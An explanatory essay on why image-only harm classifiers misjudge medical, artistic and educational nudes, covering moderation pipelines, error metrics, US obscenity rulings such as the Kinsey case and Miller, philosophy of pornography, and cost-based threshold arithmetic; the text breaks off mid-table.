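# Same image, different verdicts: how harm classifiers treat medical, artistic, journalistic and educational pictures

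## How does a platform decide about an image?

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts an online platform keeps, restricts or removes. Large platforms write rules about nudity, violence and other harmful material, and apply them using paid reviewers and software. The software includes harm classifiers, programs that score or label content by whether it breaks a rule. Pictures are particularly hard for these programs to classify because many rules depend on what a picture is for, and the same photograph can illustrate a medical leaflet or sell pornography.

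The same clinical photograph of a bare breast, with the nipple visible, might appear on a charity's breast-cancer awareness page, in a lecturer's online anatomy course, and in an advertisement for a pornography site. Under its current *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* rule, Meta removes realistic images of female nipples from Facebook and Instagram unless they show breastfeeding or protest. Images in a medical or health context, such as the charity's post, also stay up, but Meta adds a label warning that the content may be sensitive.

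The anatomy course fits Meta's rule less neatly. The preamble mentions educational reasons, but the detailed list of allowances doesn't specifically include teaching. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to hear appeals against its decisions, quotes the company's definition of a health context in *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025). That definition covers content that seeks to "inform, discuss, or educate people about health-related issues". A lecture on the structure of the breast probably qualifies and gets the same label, though a reviewer has to infer this. YouTube's *Nudity & Sexual Content Policy* explicitly allows sexual content if its primary purpose is educational, documentary, scientific or artistic and it is not gratuitous.

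Every platform removes the pornographic advertisement. Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram must also follow the stricter advertising version of Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity*, which bars nudity even where an ordinary post could contain it, though ads that target adults may show nipples in a health or breastfeeding context. YouTube removes images of breasts meant for sexual gratification. In its own similar example, a breast-cancer documentary may show nude breasts, but a user may not post clips from it to arouse viewers. The picture is identical in all of these posts, and the verdicts differ because of context, meaning everything outside the picture that bears on the decision, such as the caption, the poster, the audience and the purpose.

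### From upload to appeal

When someone uploads the photograph, a platform can first use hash matching, which takes little computation. Software reduces the image to a short digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that reviewers have already judged. These hashes can still match after small changes to the image, such as resizing. Meta typically removes exact and near-identical copies of known violations, according to its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which European Union law requires.

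When a new post matches a banked image, the platform applies its earlier decision to the new post. If a reviewer had banked the breast photograph after finding it in the pornographic advertisement, the charity's copy would match too. Meta removed a cartoon of Colombian police beating a man sixteen months after a user posted it in September 2020, because someone had wrongly added the image to a bank. The Oversight Board found that 215 users had appealed against removals of the cartoon and that 98% had won. Meta still left it in the bank until the case reached the Board.

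If nothing matches, a classifier computes a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the post is to break a given rule. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes an arrangement in which one model makes this prediction and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. That choice depends on thresholds, the scores above which the system acts. As a hypothetical example, a platform might remove everything above 0.95, send anything between 0.70 and 0.95 to a person, and leave the rest alone. A photograph that scores 0.97 would then be removed before anybody had looked at it. A score of 0.97 means a 97% chance of a violation only if engineers have checked the scores against real outcomes and adjusted them to fit.

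Platforms usually act on nudity automatically. Between January and June 2025, Meta removed 2,884,181 Facebook posts in the EU under its adult nudity rule, 2,699,160 of them (about 94%) automatically. The automated share was about 44% for violent and graphic content and 15% for bullying. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's systems handled 93.8% of violating content in the EU, across all its rules, without human review in the second half of 2025.

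Posts that reach human reviewers wait in a queue, which Meta orders by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Reviewers sometimes receive extra information about a post, and they can pass hard cases to specialists. Meta's *How review teams work* gives an image containing adult nudity as its example of a post that a reviewer can judge just by looking, and bullying as its example of one where context is key. But a reviewer probably can't judge the breast photograph just by looking at it.

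Fewer posts may reach reviewers in future. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to enforcement led by newer AI systems, each of which must first outperform existing methods in tests. People will still write the rules and make the most complex decisions.

The last step is the appeal. A user whose post was removed, or who reported a post that stayed up, can ask Meta for another review. Meta told the Oversight Board that a person reviews appeals over nudity removals except when the company is short of capacity. The median time to a decision is 0.9 hours across Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook in the EU, users lodged 396,344 appeals against nudity removals in the first half of 2025, and Meta restored 218,366 posts, roughly 55%. The ratio is approximate because some restored posts were appealed in an earlier period. If Meta upholds its decision, the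 user may be able to appeal to the Oversight Board.

### What can happen to a post

Removal is the most severe of several actions a platform can take. It can put a warning screen over a picture, so that viewers have to choose to see it. It can attach a label naming the kind of content. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes how software from an outside supplier adds labels such as "nudity" and "graphic-media" on the social network Bluesky. A platform can also restrict a post by age, which on YouTube blocks anyone who is under 18 or not signed in. Or it can demote the post, which leaves it online but shows it to fewer people. All of these count as restricting a post, although a label alone hardly limits anyone.

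Platforms can combine actions, such as labels and age restrictions. Under its nudity rule, Meta labels images of nipples in most health contexts, and if the context is gender confirmation surgery, it also restricts them to adults.

Platforms can penalize the person who posted an image. YouTube usually gives a warning for a first violation and strikes for later ones. It can terminate a channel after three strikes within 90 days, or immediately for pornography. Platforms can also stop a post from earning money, which matters to people who teach or report for a living.

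Facebook demoted 496,991 posts in the EU under the nudity heading in the first half of 2025, all of them automatically. Meta notes that a demotion does not indicate a violation, so a legitimate picture can lose much of its audience without anyone having decided that it broke a rule.

### How programs judge a picture

An image classifier is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, or weights. Engineers start with a large collection of pictures that people have labelled, for instance as "breaks the nudity rule" or "acceptable". The network computes a score from the colour values of a picture's pixels. At first the scores are little better than random. After each batch of pictures, a training program measures the gap between the scores and the labels and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After many rounds the network gives high scores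 to pictures that resemble the labelled violations, including pictures that were not in the collection. Engineers then test it on labelled pictures they had kept out of training.

Many of the labels come from ordinary moderation work. Meta's reviewers mark which policy a post broke, and the company trains its systems on those labels. Before launching a new system, Meta runs it without letting it act on posts, while reviewers check a log of what it would have done.

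An image-only classifier receives only the picture, so it must give the breast photograph the same score on the charity's page, in the anatomy course and in the advertisement. No threshold can separate the three uses.

A body-part detector, such as the widely used NudeNet, instead draws boxes around parts of the body and gives each box a name and a confidence value. Someone still has to write a rule that turns these results into a verdict, for example "flag any picture with an exposed female breast above 0.5". A reviewer can see what triggered the flag, but the verdict on the clinical photograph can be wrong even when the detector correctly identifies the breast.

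A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. An operator can put the written rule, the caption and the picture into one request and ask for a verdict with reasons, so context can affect the verdict. Guard models are trained specifically to judge whether content is safe. Google's ShieldGemma 2 and the research model LlavaGuard are two that are built on vision-language models.

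The extra input takes time to process. In *KidsNanny*, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) timed several of these programs on the same graphics card. FalconsAI, a classifier that scores the whole image, took 7.3 milliseconds per image, NudeNet took 35, ShieldGemma 2 took 1,136 and LlavaGuard took 4,138. The team was promoting its own competing product, also called KidsNanny, which is a reason to be careful with its accuracy rankings but is unlikely to account for such large differences in speed. These differences also explain why designers arrange the programs in stages. KidsNanny screens every image in about 12 milliseconds and uses a language model only for images that look doubtful or contain text.

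### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is acceptable content that a system judges to break a rule, such as the charity's post if a classifier flags it. A false negative is content that breaks a rule and that the system judges acceptable. Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 posts, of which 100 really break the nudity rule:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 60 | 40 (false negatives) | 100 |
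| Acceptable | 20 (false positives) | 880 | 900 |

Suppose 100 posts break a rule, and a classifier flags 80 posts, 60 of which break it. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule, here 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier flags, here 60 out of 100, or 0.60. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.67, and it is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class of content, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

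Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 94% in this example, but a program that flagged nothing would still reach 90%.

Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. FalconsAI had the highest precision among the image-only programs that Panchal and colleagues tested, 91%, but missed more than 59% of the unsafe pictures. F1 also depends heavily on the share of unsafe pictures in a test. In their set, 683 of the 1,054 pictures were unsafe, so a program that called every picture unsafe would have scored an F1 of 0.79, higher than ShieldGemma 2's 0.77.

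Platforms mostly publish figures related to precision. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Those figures combine all the company's rules, so precision for medical or artistic nudity could be much lower with little effect on them. In its EU filing, Meta reports an "automation overturn rate" of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together, meaning it later reversed that share of its automated actions. This rate excludes wrongful removals that nobody challenged or noticed.

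Ordinary traffic contains far fewer violations than most test sets do. Majumdar and colleagues had people judge 1,000 random Bluesky posts, text and images together, and found 2.7% unsafe. Bluesky's own moderation system had a precision of 1.00 on these posts and a recall of 0.12, for an F1 of 0.22. Google's Gemini 3.5, a vision-language model given a detailed version of the policy in its instructions, had a precision of 0.55, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.60. Gemini's F1 was much higher, but it flagged nearly as many acceptable posts as unsafe ones, so someone whose main worry is the removal of legitimate pictures might prefer Bluesky's system. The sample included only 27 unsafe posts, of which Bluesky's system caught about three.

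## Why does purpose change what is acceptable?

Platforms that allow medical or educational nudes rely on the idea that purpose changes what is acceptable, which American courts argued over long before platforms existed. One of the fullest statements of this idea comes from a dispute over erotica that a university institute had ordered for its library.

### The Kinsey case

The sex researcher Alfred Kinsey founded the Institute for Sex Research at Indiana University in 1947. The Tariff Act of 1930 banned imports of anything "obscene or immoral", and customs officers in Indianapolis began seizing the institute's parcels in its first year. Indiana University's *The Kinsey Case (1947-57)* recounts how one local official agreed to ignore the shipments, and Kinsey's lawyers then asked Washington for a formal exception. Officials in Washington delayed for years and then refused. The lawyers arranged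 a test case with the cooperation of prosecutors and customs officials in New York, and Kinsey ordered the most openly erotic things he could find for it, including 31 photographs, six Chinese paintings and some inscriptions from the walls of London lavatories. He died about a year before the case reached court.

In *United States v. 31 Photographs, Etc* (1957), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York had to decide whether the government could confiscate and destroy a collection of imported pictures. Earlier that year, in *Roth v. United States*, the Supreme Court had defined obscenity by its appeal to the average person's "prurient interest", which American law describes as a shameful or morbid interest in nudity, sex or excretion. Judge Edmund Palmieri assumed, for the sake of argument, that the pictures would have this appeal, but he still allowed them into the country.

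Palmieri relied on three facts: the institute wanted the material only for research, it would keep everything locked away from all but its staff and qualified scholars, and there was no reasonable probability that those people would take a prurient interest in it. His argument depends mostly on the third, and the evidence for it was thin. Physicians had sworn to it and the government filed nothing in reply, so he treated it as undisputed, and nobody tested whether it was true.

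To call something obscene is to say that it appeals to somebody in a certain way. Courts usually ask about the average person because most publishers sell to the public. Palmieri saw this as one application of a wider rule, which an appeals court had stated in 1936, that a judge should consider "all those whom it is likely to reach". If only researchers will see a picture, the court should ask about researchers. By the same rule, a publisher who sells to the general public can't defend a book by pointing to how a professor would read it.

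Older rulings about medical books and bodies supported him. In 1870 a Philadelphia court accepted that a teacher could show a naked body to a medical class, but held that showing it to the public outside the college would be obscene, even for an operation. In 1881 a federal court in Missouri considered passages that a publisher had taken from medical and surgical books. The judge thought them proper for doctors and students, but highly indecent in a pamphlet mailed to all classes of people, "including boys and girls". A Wisconsin judge observed in 1891 that public exposure is obscene, while undressing for a physician can be a duty. In 1930 the federal appeals court in New York required prosecutors to prove who was buying a pamphlet, because doctors, nurses or adults might properly receive something that small children should not.

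The nearest precedent came from Maryland in 1955. A microchemist, whom the judge considered at best an amateur archaeologist, had tried to import prints of erotic objects from antiquity. The judge thought most Americans would approve of keeping such prints in a museum or library, where staff could control their use, but disapprove of selling them to the public.

The judges in these cases were quite condescending, since they trusted professionals with knowledge they wanted to keep from everyone else. Palmieri noted that opinion had already changed. In 1940 a court in Washington had said that no reasonable person would still restrict medical texts to practitioners and students when standard dictionaries contained anatomical illustrations.

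Palmieri wrote that a court could also reach the same result by saying that the pictures would be obscene if ordinary people had them, but that scholars have a conditional privilege to import them. He called the two theories opposite sides of one coin, because the scientist's interest in the material both justifies the privilege and makes its appeal something other than prurient. The choice of theory made no difference to Kinsey's institute, but it matters to anyone who writes rules. An anatomy lecturer's nude breaks no rule under the first theory, while under the second it needs an exception, like those in written policies that allow otherwise forbidden content for a stated purpose. A rule with exceptions also has to settle who carries the burden of proof. In a 1940 ruling that Palmieri cited for the privilege, the prosecution had to prove that a seller had abused it, but a rule could instead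 require the person claiming an exception to prove that it applies.

The government objected that this would leave officials with no workable criteria. Palmieri replied that nobody disputed the facts in this case, and that he couldn't see why the reactions of a known group should be harder to determine than those of a hypothetical average man. He refused to let customs officers ask whether the research was necessary or valuable. He also didn't expect a rash of bogus sex institutes. Officials could check whether an institution was genuine, treat multiple copies of one item as strong evidence against a scholarly motive, and be sceptical of individuals without a recognized institution. His reasoning applies much better to a parcel addressed to a university than to an upload from a stranger, because a platform often can't check the stranger's stated purpose.

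Palmieri's reasoning also depended on the images being kept in a locked room. A charity that posts a clinical photograph on a public page cannot control who sees it, so his argument would protect the post only if the platform limited its audience or ordinary viewers would also see the photograph as medical.

### Marketing and merit

Nine years later, in *Ginzburg v. United States* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning against a publisher. It upheld Ralph Ginzburg's conviction for mailing the magazine *EROS*, a newsletter and a short book, *The Housewife's Handbook on Selective Promiscuity*. The book's author had earlier printed it privately and advertised it to members of medical and psychiatric associations. She sold more than 12,000 copies, and several witnesses said they found it useful in their professional practice. A prosecutor acknowledged at sentencing that the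 government would not have brought charges over the *Handbook* if Ginzburg had sold and advertised it only to physicians.

Ginzburg advertised to everyone and dwelt on the sexual imagery. His company tried to mail *EROS* from two Pennsylvania hamlets called Intercourse and Blue Ball, and with each advertisement for the *Handbook* it promised a refund if postal censors stopped the book. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, gave three reasons why this marketing should count. A buyer who has been promised arousal looks for that and ignores the rest of the book. Brazen advertising makes the material more offensive to people who dislike it. The sales pitch also helps a court judge whether the social value a publisher claims at trial is genuine. Brennan limited the point to close cases, in which marketing may decide the outcome.

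On the same day, the Court decided *Memoirs v. Massachusetts*, about the eighteenth-century novel *Fanny Hill*. Massachusetts had asked its courts to condemn the book itself, regardless of how any seller had promoted it. The Supreme Court held that judges in such a case must consider all the book's possible uses, and that the mere risk of someone exploiting it was not enough to condemn it.

Two of the Ginzburg dissents still have force. Justice William Douglas wrote that a book "should stand on its own", whatever the reasons for writing it or the tricks used to sell it, and that no advertising campaign could make the Song of Solomon less worthy of protection. His objection would be stronger if the majority had banned the *Handbook*, but Brennan was judging how one man sold it, and he stressed that others might still distribute it properly. Justice Hugo Black's complaint is harder to answer.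 He thought that neither Ginzburg, who was going to prison for five years, nor anyone else could have known beforehand that Ginzburg was committing a crime. A standard that depends on circumstances is hard to predict, for a publisher then or for someone posting a picture now.

*Miller v. California* (1973), in which the U.S. Supreme Court set out the basic test that American courts still use, began with explicit brochures that a restaurant manager in Newport Beach opened in the company of his mother. Neither had asked for them. Under the test a work is obscene only if it meets all of these conditions:

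- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest.
- It depicts sexual conduct, which state law must specifically define, in a patently offensive way.
- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Chief Justice Warren Burger gave medical textbooks as an example of works that need graphic illustrations. He also repeated an earlier warning that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf doesn't redeem an otherwise obscene book. According to EBSCO's *Miller v. California and Paris Adult Theatre v. Slaton*, the Court added in 1987 that judges must measure a work's serious value by the views of a reasonable person and by national standards, so its artistic value doesn't depend on local taste.

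Unlike Palmieri's argument, the value clause protects a medical textbook on a public shelf no matter who opens it, because the value belongs to the work. The clause is less helpful when someone posts one photograph from the textbook on its own, since "as a whole" might then mean the picture, the post or the original book. All of these rulings concern what American governments may punish or confiscate, and a private platform can forbid much more.

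### Art, pornography and use

Philosophers have tried to say what makes a picture pornographic. Rea (2001), in *What Is Pornography?*, starts with a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe. It appeared in a calendar in the late 1940s, and two states banned it. *Life* magazine printed it in October 1996. Rea expects most people to agree that the same picture would have been pornographic in *Hustler*, and asks what the difference could be. Viewers' use of a picture for arousal isn't enough to make it pornographic, because generations of boys used the Sears catalog that way without making it pornography. An intention to arouse isn't enough either, since a woman who has an explicit photograph taken for her husband isn't a pornographer.

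Rea's own definition has two steps. A person uses something as pornography if they want its content to arouse or gratify them, would otherwise have little desire to look at it, and are not motivated by a belief that it is meant to foster intimacy with its subject. Something is pornography if it is reasonable to believe that most of its intended audience will use it that way. The definition applies to individual copies, so the calendar's copies of the Monroe photograph can be pornography while *Life*'s copies are not. Rea compares pornography to money, because whether something is money also depends on how people can be expected to treat it. He imagines an island whose inhabitants respond to pictures of shoes as readers elsewhere respond to *Penthouse*. He concludes that the island's shoe magazines, which a nudity detector would not flag, are pornographic.

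Rea's account has the drawback of leaving some cases undecided. He isn't sure about the film *Showgirls*, because its rating suggested one kind of audience and its advertising another. He considers this uncertainty accurate, because if we don't know what to expect of the target audience, we don't know whether the film is pornography.

Jerrold Levinson draws a firmer line, between pornography and art. In a 2005 argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Erotic Art*, he says that erotic art aims at a response that involves attention to form, meaning how the artist has made the picture, whereas pornography aims at arousal and release, and so invites the viewer to ignore form and attend to the body shown. He considers the two responses incompatible and concludes that nothing can be both erotic art and pornography, though he also offers a more cautious version, that nothing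 can succeed as both at the same time.

Hans Maes disputes the premises and argues that the strong conclusion wouldn't follow from them anyway. A maker can aim at two incompatible responses so long as nobody has to have both at once. One viewer might study the line of an explicit print while another uses it for arousal, or the same viewer might do each on different days. The logic seems right to me, though it leaves Levinson's cautious version largely intact.

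*Thérèse Philosophe*, a French pornographic novel from 1748, gives Maes some support. It used its sex scenes to teach a materialist philosophy, which readers could hardly have followed without them.

If art and pornography can overlap, a moderator who finds artistic merit in a picture hasn't shown that it isn't pornographic, so a rule has to state which finding prevails. The philosopher Anne Eaton gives a reason to distrust the distinction itself. She argues that it grew out of class in sixteenth-century Italy, where erotic images became unacceptable when printing made them widely available and threatened an elite privilege. Palmieri's confidence in recognized institutions is open to a similar doubt, because a museum's standing, rather than its purpose, can make a picture acceptable.

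Ordinary viewers classify nude images without a formal definition. In a 2001 interview study, the sociologist Beth Eck examined how people sort these images into art, pornography and information. When an image is ambiguous, a viewer may settle on one of these categories to resolve the ambiguity. In another article, based on 45 interviews, Eck reported that men and women shared familiar ways of interpreting female nudes but had few for male ones. Men tended to reject seductive male nudes or say they weren't interested, while women either rejected them or welcomed them with some guilt. If the people who label training pictures have the same habits, their labels for male nudes may be less consistent.

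### Four meanings of context

The word "context" covers at least four things in these arguments, including what the photographer or painter meant the picture to do (the maker's intent) and what the picture is for in a particular post (the poster's purpose). In Ginzburg's case, the equivalent of the poster's purpose was the way he sold the *Handbook*. He was convicted because of it, although the author had sold the same book to doctors without trouble.

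The audience is whoever will see the picture. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), a separate case with a similar name, the Supreme Court upheld a shopkeeper's conviction under a law against selling "girlie" magazines to anyone under 17, although the magazines were not obscene for adults. The likely effect is how those viewers will respond. For Palmieri, this question decided the case, and the institute's purpose and restricted audience helped answer it.

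Effects on individual viewers are, by themselves, a poor guide to whether a picture is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Guy Sircello, who reported sexual stirrings while looking at an austere still life by Zurbarán.

Rea gives the case of a man who charges friends and neighbors to look at explicit photographs of his wife that were meant only for him. The maker's intent was private and affectionate, but the husband's purpose is now profit, the audience has changed, and the likely effect is arousal. Rea concludes that the photographs are still not pornography, because what counts is the audience they were made for. Brennan's approach would give more weight to how the husband is selling them. A moderator who went by the maker's intent would reach a different verdict from one who went by the present use.

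Rea's answer would probably change online, because every upload creates a new copy for a new audience. He notes that if somebody later published a private nude, the published copies would probably be pornographic.

### Harms that purpose does not cancel

Whether the wife consented may matter more than whether the husband's photographs count as pornography. If she agreed to let only him see them, he wrongs her by showing them to the neighbors or even to an art class, because a poster's good purpose can't replace another person's consent.

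Obscenity law concentrates on viewers and largely overlooks the people in the pictures. Palmieri asked how researchers would respond to the 31 photographs and did not discuss whether the people in them had agreed to pose or to be seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that coercion and violence can occur in the making of art as well as pornography, citing the story of Benvenuto Cellini and his *Nymph of Fontainebleau*. An artist may paint a rape to protest against rape without involving a victim, but a photograph of an actual rape always involves one, whatever its caption.

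American law doesn't weigh value against harm in the usual way when a picture shows the sexual abuse of a child. As Teaching American History's *Miller v. California* notes, the Supreme Court excluded child pornography as a category from First Amendment protection in *New York v. Ferber* (1982). Making the picture harms a child, and circulating it can harm that child again, so claiming that it is art, research or journalism does not make it acceptable. The category covers sexual depictions, so a picture of a naked child in a medical textbook doesn't automatically fall into it.

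The dignity of identifiable victims is a harder question, because a good purpose does count for something here. Tomasz Ferenc, a sociologist of photography and the body, discusses pictures of forced nudity taken to humiliate the victims, including German photographs from the Holocaust. A history teacher may show such a photograph as evidence of the crime, which is close to the opposite of what the photographer intended. But the people in it had no say in being stripped, photographed or shown to a class, so even a teacher with good reason to use the picture also has a reason to crop it, hide a face or choose a different one.

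## Why can the image alone not settle the verdict?

A history teacher could post a photograph for a class, and someone else could post the same photograph to mock the victims in it. An image-only classifier gives both posts the same score, so a platform that relies on it gets one of them wrong if one should stay up and the other should come down. A better image-only classifier would have the same problem, because its only input would still be the picture.

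### The lowest possible error

The size of this problem can be worked out exactly. Call the image x, and let p be the probability that a post containing x breaks the rule. A classifier that allows x is wrong about a share p of those posts. One that removes x is wrong about the rest, a share of 1 − p. Choosing at random for each post gives an error rate somewhere in between, so the best possible result is the smaller of the two numbers, written min(p, 1 − p). The same reasoning applies to every image, which gives a limit for image-only classifiers as a group:

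lowest error rate = average of min(p, 1 − p)

The Bayes error is the lowest average error any classifier can reach using the image alone, with each image counted as often as people post it. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) traces the formula to a 1968 paper. The Bayes error is zero only when the input completely separates the classes, as *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) points out.

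In an invented example, people post one image 1,000 times. The image is acceptable in 700 posts and breaks the rule in 300, so p, the share of posts that break the rule, is 0.3. Allowing every copy would cause 300 errors, and removing every copy would cause 700. An image-only classifier can't be expected to make fewer than 300 errors.

More training data doesn't help, because a million more labelled copies of the image would only establish more precisely that p is 0.3. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a learner's lack of knowledge and shrinks with more examples, from aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when the learner knows all the probabilities. Adding information to the input can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, since two groups that overlap on one measurement may separate completely when a second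 is added. The paper adds that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data.

A caption can serve as the second measurement. Suppose a program reads the captions in the example and correctly classifies 90% of the posts of each kind. It wrongly flags 70 of the 700 acceptable posts and misses 30 of the 300 violations, making 100 errors instead of 300. A program that was right only 60% of the time would make 400 errors, which is worse than not using captions at all. If the platform cares equally about both kinds of mistake, it should ignore any signal in this example that is right less than 70% of the time.

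Even calibrated scores, meaning scores that match real outcomes, don't solve the problem. Ushio and colleagues note that a program is well calibrated if it gives every item the same score, equal to the overall share of positives. A classifier that gave all 1,000 copies a score of 0.3 would therefore be well calibrated, but it couldn't distinguish the lecture from the advertisement.

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) collected 10,000 memes to test models that combine pictures and words. For many of the hateful memes, it included harmless versions made by changing only the words or only the picture. Half the test memes were hateful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Image-only models were right about 52% to 53% of the time, and the best model that used both picture and text reached about 69%. Only a fifth of the test memes reused a hateful meme's picture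 with different words, so reused pictures explain only part of the image-only result. Most of the other pictures probably revealed little on their own either. These models are out of date, and a later section covers whether current ones use context correctly. Trained people who saw the whole meme agreed with the final label 84.7% of the time, so context doesn't remove all error even for people.

A platform could estimate the lowest possible error on its own images with a method from Ishida and colleagues that needs no classifier. Several people label each item, and the estimate is the share of labels that disagree with the majority, averaged over all items. For moderation, reviewers could judge many posts of the same picture, each with its caption and account, to find out how often the right verdict differs between posts.

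The estimated lower limit on error depends on what the labellers can see. Ushio and colleagues describe a set of photographs for which the estimate was higher than an existing model's error rate, which is impossible for a true limit. The new labellers had seen shrunken photographs, while the original labels reflected the full-size ones. In moderation, the estimate could easily be too low instead. People who see only a nude may all mark it as a violation, and the estimate would then be close to zero even though their labels were wrong for 700 of the 1,000 posts.

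### What a picture can show about its purpose

The argument is much weaker for pictures that carry visible signs of their purpose. Surgical drapes suggest an operation, and a gallery wall suggests an exhibition. A charity may print its advice across the photograph, so part of the context is in the image. Classifiers can learn to recognise such signs from labelled examples without receiving a caption.

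Suppose the 1,000 posts contain two different photographs of the same kind of subject, each posted 500 times. One shows a clinical setting, and 2% of its posts break the rule. The other has a plain background, and 58% of its posts do. Overall, 300 posts still break the rule, but the best image-only classifier now allows the clinical photograph and removes the plain one. It wrongly allows 10 posts of the first and wrongly removes 210 of the second, for a total of 220 errors. The visible clinical setting helps the hospital, but nearly all the remaining errors affect people who posted the plain photograph for good reasons.

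Cropping can remove the signs that help distinguish an artistic nude from a pornographic one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates how classes that are easy to separate begin to overlap when part of an image is missing. If somebody crops out the gallery wall, the remaining nude may look just like one from a pornography site. Even when the signs are visible, they are only statistical evidence, since a pornographer can also shoot in a room with white walls and frames.

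For some images, p is close to 0 or 1. An ordinary landscape is acceptable under nearly any caption, and no caption makes a picture of child sexual abuse acceptable. The image can also settle the verdict if the rule ignores purpose. If a platform bans all nudity, a classifier that removes the anatomy lecturer's photograph is correct by the platform's standard, and the rule causes the over-removal. The minimum-error argument matters most for underdetermined cases, which are posts whose verdict depends on context that the system doesn't have.

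### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far both kinds of mistake have counted equally, and few platforms would accept that. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, here a wrongful removal, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, a violation that stays up. If a post has probability p of breaking the rule, removing it has an expected cost of C_FP × (1 − p), and leaving it up has an expected cost of C_FN × p. Removal is cheaper when

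C_FP × (1 − p) < C_FN × p

Adding C_FP × p to both sides and dividing by the sum of the costs gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is a standard result. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) derives it for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) points out that it can therefore be right to act on the less likely possibility, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

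For the image with p = 0.3, removal likewise becomes the better choice once a miss is more than 7/3 (0.7 ÷ 0.3) times as bad as a wrongful removal. Above that ratio, a platform removes every copy even though it knows that 70% of them are acceptable. The table shows the totals if a wrongful removal counts as 1 and a miss as 3.

| Policy for the 1,000 posts | Wrongful removals | Misses | Errors | Total cost |
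|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every copy | 0 | 300 | 300 | 900 |
| Remove every copy | 700 | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Follow the 90% context signal | 70 | 30 | 100 | 160 |

Context also makes a cautious platform less likely to remove legitimate posts. The signal marks 660 posts as acceptable, and only 30 of them break the rule. Removing all 660 would be justified only if a miss were more than 21 times as harmful as a wrongful removal, compared with 7/3 times when the platform sees only the picture.

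A warning screen can do less harm than leaving every copy up or removing them all. Suppose a screen does 0.2 units of harm to an acceptable post and reduces the harm from a violation from 3 units to 1. Screening all 1,000 copies would then do 440 units of harm. These figures are invented too, but they suggest why a platform that can't determine purpose might prefer to restrict a picture. The screen would still cover 700 people's legitimate posts.

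Conversely, if the scores are calibrated, a threshold of T implies that the platform treats a miss as (1 − T) ÷ T times as bad as a wrongful removal. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly censors comments with the Palestinian flag emoji on Instagram* cites an October 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta, after Hamas attacked Israel, had lowered the confidence its systems needed before suppressing "hostile speech" in the Palestinian market from 80% to 25%. By this formula, a miss went from being a quarter as bad as a wrongful removal to three times as bad, a twelvefold change. That measure concerned text, but if a platform applied the same two thresholds to the image with p = 0.3, every copy would stay up at 80% and be removed at 25%.

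Meta also lowered its threshold for graphic images and video in the conflict. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* doesn't give the size of the change, but the Board acknowledges that it reduced misses and increased wrongful removals. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. He called this a trade-off in which "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

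Moving a threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other only because the information stays the same. A platform with poor information can make many mistakes of both kinds. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, describes Facebook's March 2020 ban on advertisements for medical face masks, which was meant to stop profiteering. Facebook's automated systems hampered volunteers who were sewing masks for medical workers, while BuzzFeed reported that the company was still making money from advertisements the ban should have stopped.

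The system can abstain from deciding some cases. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that cost thresholds are unreliable when a classifier's probabilities are overconfident, and criticizes methods that force a decision on every item. On a platform, abstaining usually means sending the post to a person, which helps only if that person has more information than the classifier had. In the Al-Shifa case, a user posted a video of dead and injured people with a caption condemning the attack. Meta's systems removed it, then automatically rejected the user's appeal because its classifiers indicated high confidence in a violation. The Board thought it unclear whether those classifiers could send such a post to a reviewer when its caption condemned the violence.

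### How averages hide the damage

A low overall error rate can conceal a high one for a small group of pictures. The following numbers are illustrative. A platform receives 1,000,000 images, of which 10,000 break its nudity rule and 20,000 are legitimate nudes from museums, clinics and classrooms. Its classifier catches 95% of the violations. It also wrongly flags 35% of the legitimate nudes, and nothing else. (The next section gives measured rates for art.)

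| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Legitimate nudes | 7,000 | 13,000 | 20,000 |
| Everything else | 0 | 970,000 | 970,000 |

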